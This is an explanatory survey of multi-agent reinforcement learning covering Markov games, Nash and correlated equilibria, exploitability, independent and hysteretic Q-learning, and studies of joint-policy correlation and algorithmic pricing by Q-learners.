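# Independent learners, actor-critic and mean-field methods for finding equilibrium policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

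## Markov games, learning agents and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Examples of such agents are cars at a junction, bidders in a market and poker players. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, trace the single-agent field back to Thorndike's 1898 experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. They call 2019 a boom year for the multi-agent branch, as the program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II that year.

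A single agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward. When several agents have different rewards, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others, so researchers usually look for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own. The simplest approach is to have every agent run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. Actor-critic methods can give the agents extra information during training. Mean-field methods replace a large number of agents with their average or distribution, and some take the limit of infinitely many agents.

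### From one agent to many

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The best attainable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

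$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026) illustrates the Bellman equation in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* with a slippery corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. In the middle cell the equation is $V=0.8+0.18V$, so $V\approx0.976$, and in the left cell the value is about 0.857. With a single agent, the Bellman equation always has exactly one solution and some optimal policy is deterministic, but neither is guaranteed once there is a second agent.

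A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, extends this model to $n$ agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Each agent $i$ has its own action set $A_i$ and its own reward $r_i(s,a)$, where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is now the joint action. At every step all agents see the state and choose simultaneously, each collects its reward, and the environment draws the next state from $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A joint policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ assigns one policy to each agent. Since the agents randomise separately, the probability of a joint action is the product $\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. Agent $i$'s value function is

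$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

A finite-horizon Markov game stops after $H$ steps, the discount is optional, and a policy may also depend on the step number. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single step is a matrix game, which can be written as a payoff table. The reward structure matters most for what follows. In a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward, in a two-player zero-sum game one agent's gain is the other's loss, and a general-sum game has no such restriction.

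The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with five actions each have $5^{20}$, or about $9.5\times10^{13}$, joint actions in every state. A table with one four-byte value for each would take up about 380 terabytes per state, and a twenty-first agent would make it five times larger. The twenty separate policies need only 100 probabilities for the same state. This difference is the practical reason for using agents that ignore the joint action and consider only their own actions.

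Such reasoning is exact as long as the others stand still. Hold the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of all agents except $i$ fixed. What the others do in a state then follows an unchanging distribution, and averaging over it gives

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$
$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These define an ordinary Markov decision process, called the induced decision problem of agent $i$. The optimal policies of this process are agent $i$'s best responses to the other agents' policies.

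The prisoner's dilemma gives a small example. Two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. If one agent plays tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, the other faces a decision problem with two states, one for each move it could have made last. Garrido-Merchán solves this problem for $\gamma=0.6$. The best response alternates between defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating once so that tit-for-tat will cooperate again. Its discounted return is 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation. Single-agent methods are enough for this calculation. If the tit-for-tat player were itself learning, however, $P_i$ and $\bar r_i$ would shift with every change in its policy.

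### How a single agent learns

Q-learning estimates the optimal $Q$-values from experience, without a model of the environment. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$ changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far a new observation moves the old estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The steps then stay large enough to correct any initial error but shrink enough to average out noise. The proof also assumes one fixed Markov decision process and a look-up table; with other ways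 of storing the values, the method may not converge.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them along an estimate of the gradient of its expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one of the most commonly used estimators as

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

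an average over sampled steps. Here $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)$, that is, how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so. A greedy Q-learner picks one action per state, whereas a policy of this kind can represent a lottery over actions, and many games have no equilibrium without lotteries.

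Actor-critic methods split the work in two. The actor is the policy $\pi_\theta$. The critic is a learned estimate $v_w(s)$ of the value function, and its job is to supply the advantages. In the simplest version the advantage of a step is

$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma v_w(s_{t+1})-v_w(s_t),$$

which is positive when the step went better than the critic had predicted. Training fits the critic by least squares: it lowers the average of $\tfrac12\big(v_w(s_t)-\hat R_t\big)^2$, where $\hat R_t$ is an estimate of the return that actually followed. The actor meanwhile climbs the policy gradient with the critic's advantages in it.

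Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the actor-critic method that most later experiments with many agents build on. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Each round, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays it out, begins with a batch of play under the current policy. The agent estimates the advantages and then updates actor and critic many times on that one batch. The data grow stale as the policy moves away from the one that produced them, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ and maximises

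$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The usual value of $\epsilon$ is around 0.2, according to *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021). The objective then stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before, and stops rewarding decreases in a bad action's probability once it is 0.8 times as likely. If an update has instead made a bad action 1.5 times as likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient pushes the action's probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to move further but does not bound the ratio, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against reading it as a hard limit or a safety guarantee. Implementations often add an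 entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, to encourage exploration.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

Each agent's policy then solves the decision problem that the others' policies induce. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a combination of strategies "self-countering". When the policies depend only on the current state and the inequality holds from every state, economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

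Exploitability measures the distance from this condition. From a starting state $s_0$, agent $i$'s possible gain is

$$g_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s_0)-V_i^{\pi}(s_0).$$

All the gains are zero exactly when no agent can improve from $s_0$. Some studies report the sum of the gains, often called NashConv, while others report the average or the maximum. A number given without its normalisation can therefore be misread by a factor of $n$.

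The game of Chicken illustrates the definitions. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or dare. The row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both agents yield, either could switch to daring and get 7 instead of 6. Each gain is 1, so the exploitability of this outcome is 2 if the gains are summed and 1 if they are averaged. If exactly one agent dares, neither gains by switching, so the game has two equilibria in pure actions. It also has a mixed equilibrium. If the opponent dares with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $7(1-q)$ for daring and $6(1-q)+2q$ for yielding, and the two are equal at $q=1/3$. When both agents dare with probability 1/3, neither can gain by switching, and each has an expected payoff of $14/3$, or about 4.67.

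### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Agents that share a random signal can do better than that. Let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over joint actions. A device draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by any rule $\phi_i$ that replaces recommended actions by others:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i})\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big]\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } \phi_i: A_i\to A_i,$$

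where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. In a coarse correlated equilibrium the inequality need only hold for constant rules. The agent must then decide whether to leave before it sees its recommendation, and if it leaves it commits to one fixed action.

In Chicken, if the device puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash, each agent gets an average of $(6+7+2)/3=5$, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. When an agent is told to dare, the other will yield, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. When an agent is told to yield, the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying gives an average of 4 and disobeying gives 3.5. Neither agent therefore gains by disobeying. Garrido-Merchán shows that the highest total in a correlated equilibrium comes from putting probability 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each of the two outcomes where one agent dares. Each agent then gets an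 average of 5.25, and an agent told to yield is indifferent between obeying and daring.

In Chicken, as in any two-by-two game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide. Committing to "always dare" changes an agent's play only when the recommendation would have been to yield, and correlated equilibrium already rules out a gain from disobeying that recommendation. With three actions, the two concepts can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose the device picks one of the three moves with equal probability and recommends it to both agents, so that every round is a tie. An agent that commits to rock beforehand meets rock, paper and scissors equally often and still averages zero, and the same holds for the other two moves. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent that hears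 its recommendation also knows the other's move and could win every round by playing whatever beats it.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are finite lists of linear inequalities in $\sigma$, so a linear program can find either kind for a matrix game written out in full. At run time, however, the agents must all read the same random signal before they act.

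In a Markov game, the same definitions apply with whole policies in place of actions. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, define a coarse correlated equilibrium as a distribution over joint policies such that no agent can improve its expected result by switching to a single policy of its own, even one that depends on the entire history of play. The distribution usually gives equal weight to the joint policy used in each episode of learning. It can be a coarse correlated equilibrium even if none of those joint policies is a Nash equilibrium.

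### Existence, multiplicity and quality

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium, meaning one whose policies depend only on the current state. The agents may have different discount factors. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent decision problem. This problem has a unique optimal value, because the Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two value estimates, and the policies that attain this value form a convex set. Every joint policy thus has a convex set of joint best responses, and a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting joint policy. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash had used for matrix games, guarantees a joint policy that is a best response to itself.

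The argument gives no procedure for finding the equilibrium. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof that looks more like an algorithm. It uses an update that raises the probability of each action that beats the current policy, in proportion to the action's advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when the update leaves it unchanged. Such a fixed point exists, but repeated updates may not lead to it. The paper also proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely.

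A game can also have several equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but Nash noted that this does not hold in general for other games. For example, suppose two friends want to meet, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers football. Meeting at the opera gives the first friend 2 and the second 1, meeting at the football gives them 1 and 2, and missing each other gives both 0. Both meetings are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each friend goes to their favourite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. An algorithm reported to have "converged to a Nash equilibrium" could have reached any of these three.

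An equilibrium can also leave every agent worse off than another outcome would. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each agent a reward of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. In the stag hunt, the better outcome is also an equilibrium, but agents can still end up at the worse one. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. If both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone, because the one who switched would get 1 instead of 3.

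The equilibria also depend on what the policies can remember. If the prisoner's dilemma repeats and policies ignore the past, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. If both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate throughout, and this is an equilibrium when $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. Against tit-for-tat, the alternating policy described earlier earns more than cooperation when $\gamma = 0.6$, but when $\gamma = 0.7$ it earns 9.80 and cooperation earns 10. How often agents cooperate in an experiment therefore depends on their memory and discount factor as much as on the learning rule.

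### Computing an equilibrium and learning one

Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can look for an equilibrium without playing a single move. In a common-payoff game a central planner can treat the joint action as the action of one agent and solve a Markov decision process, at the cost of the very large action set. For two-player zero-sum games Shapley's method replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation by the value of a matrix game:

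$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with $\gamma=0.9$ that alternates between two states regardless of the agents' actions. In state 0, the row agent wins 1 if the two actions match and loses 1 otherwise, so a single round is worth 0 to it under best play. In state 1, its payoffs are 0 and 3 in the first row and 2 and −1 in the second, and a single round is worth 1. The row agent's equilibrium values therefore satisfy $V(0)=0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1)=1+0.9\,V(0)$, which gives $V(0)\approx 4.74$.

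The same game shows why rewards alone are a poor guide to progress. Suppose the row agent plays its first action with probability 0.8 in both states and the column agent plays its first action with probability 0.25. The row agent then earns 6.71 from state 0, well above its equilibrium value. If only the column agent switched to its best response, the row agent would earn −1.26. If only the row agent switched, it would earn 13.29. The column agent could therefore gain 7.97 and the row agent 6.58, for a total exploitability of 14.55. Calculating this requires solving a decision problem for each agent with the other's policy fixed, because the rewards the agents earn against each other are not enough to determine it.

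In general-sum games, no single operation can replace the maximum. The matrix game at a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the planner needs a rule from outside the game to choose among them. Garrido-Merchán recounts that in 2005 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues built pairs of games with identical $Q$-functions but different unique stationary equilibria, so no rule can determine the equilibrium from the $Q$-values alone.

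Agents that learn by playing start without a model of the game, so they must estimate what they need from sampled rewards and transitions while they act. Deng and colleagues distinguish an offline setting from an online one. In the offline setting, one algorithm controls all the players and is meant to steer them to an equilibrium. In the online setting, the learner controls a single player against arbitrary opponents and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the learner's shortfall against a benchmark policy in hindsight.

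Guarantees also depend on what each agent observes. Yorulmaz and colleagues study agents that cannot see one another's policies, payoffs or random draws, under two kinds of feedback. With full feedback, an agent learns after each episode the exact $Q$-value of every action in every state, given what the others just played. With partial feedback, it sees only the states it passed through, the actions it took and the costs it incurred. Independent learners, which update from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment, ordinarily have only partial feedback. To extend their algorithm to this case, Yorulmaz and colleagues had to make every agent keep trying all its actions, hold the policies fixed for blocks of episodes while the agents gathered data, and assume that play reaches every state with some minimum probability.

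## Independent Q-learners and the environment that moves under them

An independent learner updates its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards. In a Markov game where every agent sees the state, agent $i$ learns from records of the form $(s_t,a_{i,t},r_{i,t},s_{t+1})$, which leave out the other agents' actions. Yorulmaz and colleagues use a strict version of this definition that rules out any communication during training, and they also call it radically uncoupled learning.

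Agents that communicate don't meet this definition, even if they have no central controller. Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) compared independent learners with agents that told each other what they saw, replayed each other's successful episodes or averaged their learned policies. Agents that train a shared network don't meet the definition either, because each learns from every agent's experience. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) call their agents independent but train a single network on every agent's experience wherever the agents have the same observations and actions. This is common practice, so "independent" in an experimental paper may mean only that no agent models the others. Independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own data, is used both with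 and without a shared network.

### Independent Q-learning

Tan's agents are hunters that chase randomly moving prey on a grid. A hunter sees the position of the nearest prey relative to itself, if the prey is within its limited field of vision, and moves one cell up, down, left or right. It receives a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. Each hunter $i$ keeps its own table $Q_i(s,a_i)$ and repeats three steps:

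1. It observes $s$ and draws an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a_i)/T}$. A high temperature $T$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one favours the action with the highest estimate.
2. It receives a reward $r_i$ and observes the next state $s'$.
3. It updates the entry $Q_i(s,a_i)$ by the usual Q-learning rule, using $r_i$ and $s'$.

This is unmodified single-agent Q-learning. The other hunters affect the update only through $r_i$ and $s'$, and the table stays the same size regardless of how many there are.

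Independent hunters caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. When one hunter could capture prey alone, sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but did not improve the final result. When a capture took two hunters, those that could sense their partners learned slowly at first but then reached a level of performance that independent hunters never did. Hunters with a short field of vision, however, trained worse when they shared what they saw. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in a predator-prey grid with limits on speed and stamina, centralised Q-learning had no consistent advantage and independent learners often beat it, even though all agents saw the full state.

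### Why the single-agent proof no longer applies

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges assumes one fixed Markov decision process. While the other agents learn, the decision problem that agent $i$ faces changes whenever their policies change. The rules of the game stay the same, but samples of the same action in the same state no longer have the same mean, so the Q-table has no fixed target to converge to. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

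The stag hunt from the previous section shows the effect. Hunting the stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner joins in and 1 if not, and hunting hares always gives 3. Suppose the partner has hunted the stag 90% of the time and the agent has tried the stag 1,000 times. Its estimate for the stag is then about 3.7. If the partner changes its policy and hunts the stag only 10% of the time, the true value drops to 1.3. With step sizes of $1/n$, which satisfy the conditions of the proof, the estimate is the plain average of all samples, and the agent needs another 412 stag hunts before it falls below 3. A constant step size of 0.1 would need about four, but the estimate would keep fluctuating with every sample.

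A replay buffer makes the problem worse. Deep Q-networks, which store the $Q$-values in a neural network instead of a table, usually keep many past transitions in a buffer and train on random draws from it. This is sound for a single agent because old transitions follow the same probabilities as new ones. With several learners, old transitions reflect the others' past behaviour. If the buffer in the stag hunt holds 10,000 transitions in which the agent hunted stag, the agent must replace more than 2,900 of them before their average reward falls below 3. Giving more weight to samples that fit the partner's present behaviour would correct the average, but an independent learner has no access to the partner's policy, so it cannot calculate the weights.

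How much harm this does depends on whether the best response changes when the others do. In the video game Pong, Lee and colleagues played several algorithms against each other, and their independent deep Q-network came a close second to one that models its opponent. No other algorithm won more than half of its games. They suggest that a good Pong player can follow the ball and largely ignore how the opponent plays. (These agents shared a network during training, which may have helped.)

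When the best response does change, Q-learners may never converge. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, cite a matrix game of Shapley's in which two Q-learners oscillate persistently. They also cite a proof that two Q-learners converge in repeated games that are zero-sum or in which both have the same interests, if they choose actions by Tan's exponential rule.

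### The climbing game

Agents can converge to a poor outcome even when they share the same reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
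| $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

There are two equilibria in pure actions, $(a_0,b_0)$ with a payoff of 11 and $(a_1,b_1)$ with 7. At first both agents explore almost uniformly, so each estimate approaches the average of a column or row:

| A's action | Average | B's action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | −6.33 | $b_0$ | −6.33 |
| $a_1$ | −7.67 | $b_1$ | −5.67 |
| $a_2$ | 3.67 | $b_2$ | 1.67 |

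The actions that could earn 11 look bad because they can also earn −30. A therefore comes to prefer $a_2$ and B comes to prefer $b_2$, which together earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, because B can earn 6 with $b_1$ as long as A keeps to $a_2$. B eventually switches, and A then finds that $a_1$ earns 7 against $b_1$ and switches too.

The agents stay there. If only one of them tries the action that could lead to 11, both receive −30. A would prefer $a_0$ to $a_1$ only if B played $b_0$ instead of $b_1$ at least 47% of the time, and B has no reason to do so while A plays $a_1$.

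Even the climb from 5 to 7 depends on how much the agents explore. Suppose B plays $b_1$ except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, when it picks one of its three actions at random. A prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.08, because $a_1$ paired with $b_0$ gives a payoff of $-30$. A therefore cannot switch to $a_1$ until exploration declines, but by then A rarely samples $a_1$ and its step size is small. Claus and Boutilier warn that these delays may make their convergence guarantee useless in complicated games. Their theorem, which they support with an informal argument, is that in repeated games with common payoffs, the probability that the agents play some equilibrium, not necessarily the best one, tends to 1 if step sizes shrink at the usual rate, every action keeps a positive probability and is tried infinitely often, and exploration fades out.

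Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which estimate a value for each joint action and count how often the partner takes each action. In simple coordination games, they did only slightly better than independent learners. Their value estimates include the payoff of 11, but they rate each of their own actions by its expected payoff against the partner's past play, which is roughly the value an independent learner estimates directly. They improved when they chose actions partly by the best payoff each could lead to. Independent learners cannot do this because they store no values for joint actions.

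### Hysteretic and lenient learning

An independent learner can still be optimistic about its own actions. In a common-payoff game a low reward may only mean that the partner was exploring, so it makes sense to discount bad news. Hysteretic Q-learning does this with two step sizes. In a game without states, let $\delta=r-Q_i(a_i)$ be the surprise in the latest reward. The update is

$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0,\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if }\delta<0,\end{cases}\qquad 0<\beta<\alpha.$$

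If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ in the climbing game and the partner plays at random, A's estimates for its three actions settle around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, and B's around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. Both agents now prefer the action that leads to the payoff of 11, and once both play it, neither has a reason to switch.

Lenient learning has a similar effect because the agent ignores many low rewards early on and fewer as it gains experience with an action. By the end the agent uses nearly every reward, and its estimates approach ordinary averages.

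Both methods go wrong when rewards are noisy, because an agent that sees only its own reward cannot tell an unlucky draw from a partner's mistake. Suppose the payoff of 7 in the climbing game becomes a coin toss between 14 and 0, which has the same mean. In the extreme case of $\beta=0$, each estimate is the highest reward the action has produced, so the agents value $a_1$ and $b_1$ at 14 and $a_0$ and $b_0$ at only 11. They choose the coin toss and earn 4 less per round on average than they would with $(a_0,b_0)$. With $\beta$ at a tenth of $\alpha$, agents that play $(a_1,b_1)$ steadily come to value it at about 12.7, still more than 11. A lenient learner can correct the error later, when it stops ignoring low rewards, but only if it still explores enough at that point to find the other equilibrium. If it stops ignoring them too early, the −30s drive it away from that equilibrium, as they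 do an ordinary Q-learner. The optimism is also unjustified when interests conflict, since a low reward may then result from an opponent's best response.

### Exploration phases and weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel address the non-stationarity by having all agents hold their policies fixed while they learn. They divide time into exploration phases. During a phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following a fixed deterministic policy, except that it tries a random action with a small probability. The others' behaviour does not change during the phase, so each agent faces a Markov decision process and the single-agent convergence result applies again. At the end of the phase, the agent checks whether its policy is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best according to its Q-table. If so, it keeps the policy. If not, it keeps the policy with some probability $\lambda$, called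 inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy among those that pass the check.

Inertia prevents the agents from missing each other forever. Suppose one of the two friends who want to meet is at the opera and the other is at the football. If both switch to their best responses at once, they swap places and miss each other again. With $\lambda=0.5$, there is a 50% chance at each update that only one of them moves, and then they meet.

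The method works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents can reach a deterministic equilibrium from any deterministic joint policy if one agent at a time switches to a strictly better best response. Some sequences of best responses may cycle, as long as another sequence leads from the cycle to an equilibrium. Common-payoff games with equal discount factors belong to this class, and so do Markov potential games with finitely many states, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes. Matching pennies does not, because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

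Arslan and Yüksel proved three results for weakly acyclic games in which some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other:

- If every phase is long enough, the joint policy is eventually an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, for any chosen $\epsilon>0$.
- If the phase lengths grow without bound, this probability tends to 1.
- If they grow fast enough, the policies converge to a single equilibrium with probability 1.

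The tolerance and the rate of random actions must also be below limits that depend on the game. The limit on $\delta$, for instance, is the smallest gap between any two different optimal $Q$-values in the same state, which the agents cannot know beforehand.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two states. The state indicates whether both agents cooperated in the previous round, but it is wrong 30% of the time. Each agent has four deterministic policies. The game has two equilibria, one in which both agents always defect and one in which both cooperate whenever the state indicates past cooperation. Arslan and Yüksel ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting joint policies. The joint policy was an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 78% with 50, 93% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. The game is simple enough to solve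 by hand, but a run with 1,000-step phases takes a million steps.

The agents must also start and end their phases together, so they need a shared clock, even though they share no other information. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* analyses a version without this requirement.

Convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee a good one. The climbing game is weakly acyclic, and its outcome can depend on who moves first. From $(a_0,b_2)$, B's best response is $b_0$, which gives 11. If A responds first, it switches to $a_2$, and further best responses lead the agents to the equilibrium that gives 7, where they stay. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) confirms that these algorithms do not guarantee the team's best outcome and proposes another that does. The convergence proof does not apply to games that are not weakly acyclic.

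### Policies that fit only one partner

When a game has several equilibria, separate training runs can end in different ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when agents from different runs meet. They trained the same pair of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then let the first agent of every run play 100 episodes with the second agent of every run. The results form a matrix, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal. If $\bar D$ is the average total reward on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

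$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They call the effect joint-policy correlation. The main test was laser tag, a grid game in which each agent sees only part of the map and earns a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. In two other games, the agents collected apples in one and walked to their destinations in the other.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss with mixed partners |
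|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Apple gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The loss was greater on larger laser-tag maps, where the agents saw a smaller part of the map. It nearly vanished in the other two games, presumably because the agents there hardly need to react to each other.

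The last column shows agents that Lanctot and colleagues trained against a mixture of earlier policies rather than one partner learning alongside them. On the largest map, these agents scored slightly less than the independent learners when playing with their own training partners (18.72 versus 20.15), but almost three times as much with partners they had not trained with (15.90 versus 5.71).

Agents can reach an equilibrium and still have a high joint-policy correlation loss. If one pair of friends learns to meet at the opera and another at the football, both pairs are in equilibrium, but a friend from the first pair will never find one from the second. Joint-policy correlation measures how much a policy depends on a particular partner, while exploitability measures how much an agent could gain by changing its policy against that partner. A recent experiment on prices tested both.

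### Pricing by Q-learners

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning agents set the prices of competing firms in a simulated market. In every period the firms choose their prices at the same time, customers divide between them, and each agent's reward is its firm's profit. The agents do not communicate. They consistently learned to charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the Nash equilibrium that competition would produce if the market lasted a single period. They also did so when firms differed in cost or demand, when there were more firms, and when the market was uncertain.

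Agents that remember past prices can sustain high prices as an equilibrium, much as tit-for-tat sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned such an equilibrium, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut its rival for one period, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

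*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) replicated the experiment with two firms and again found high prices, but its evidence went against the explanation. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when the study froze one agent's strategy and solved the other's decision problem by dynamic programming, the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. The pairs were therefore not in a Nash equilibrium, and prices stayed high because neither agent found the profitable deviation. The study also paired frozen agents from separate runs, as Lanctot and colleagues had done in laser tag, and 80% of the coordination disappeared.

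*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which supracompetitive prices persist among Q-learners, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices arise. These results hold for any number of firms and any finite list of possible prices. Once the agents stop experimenting, they settle on a fixed set of prices.

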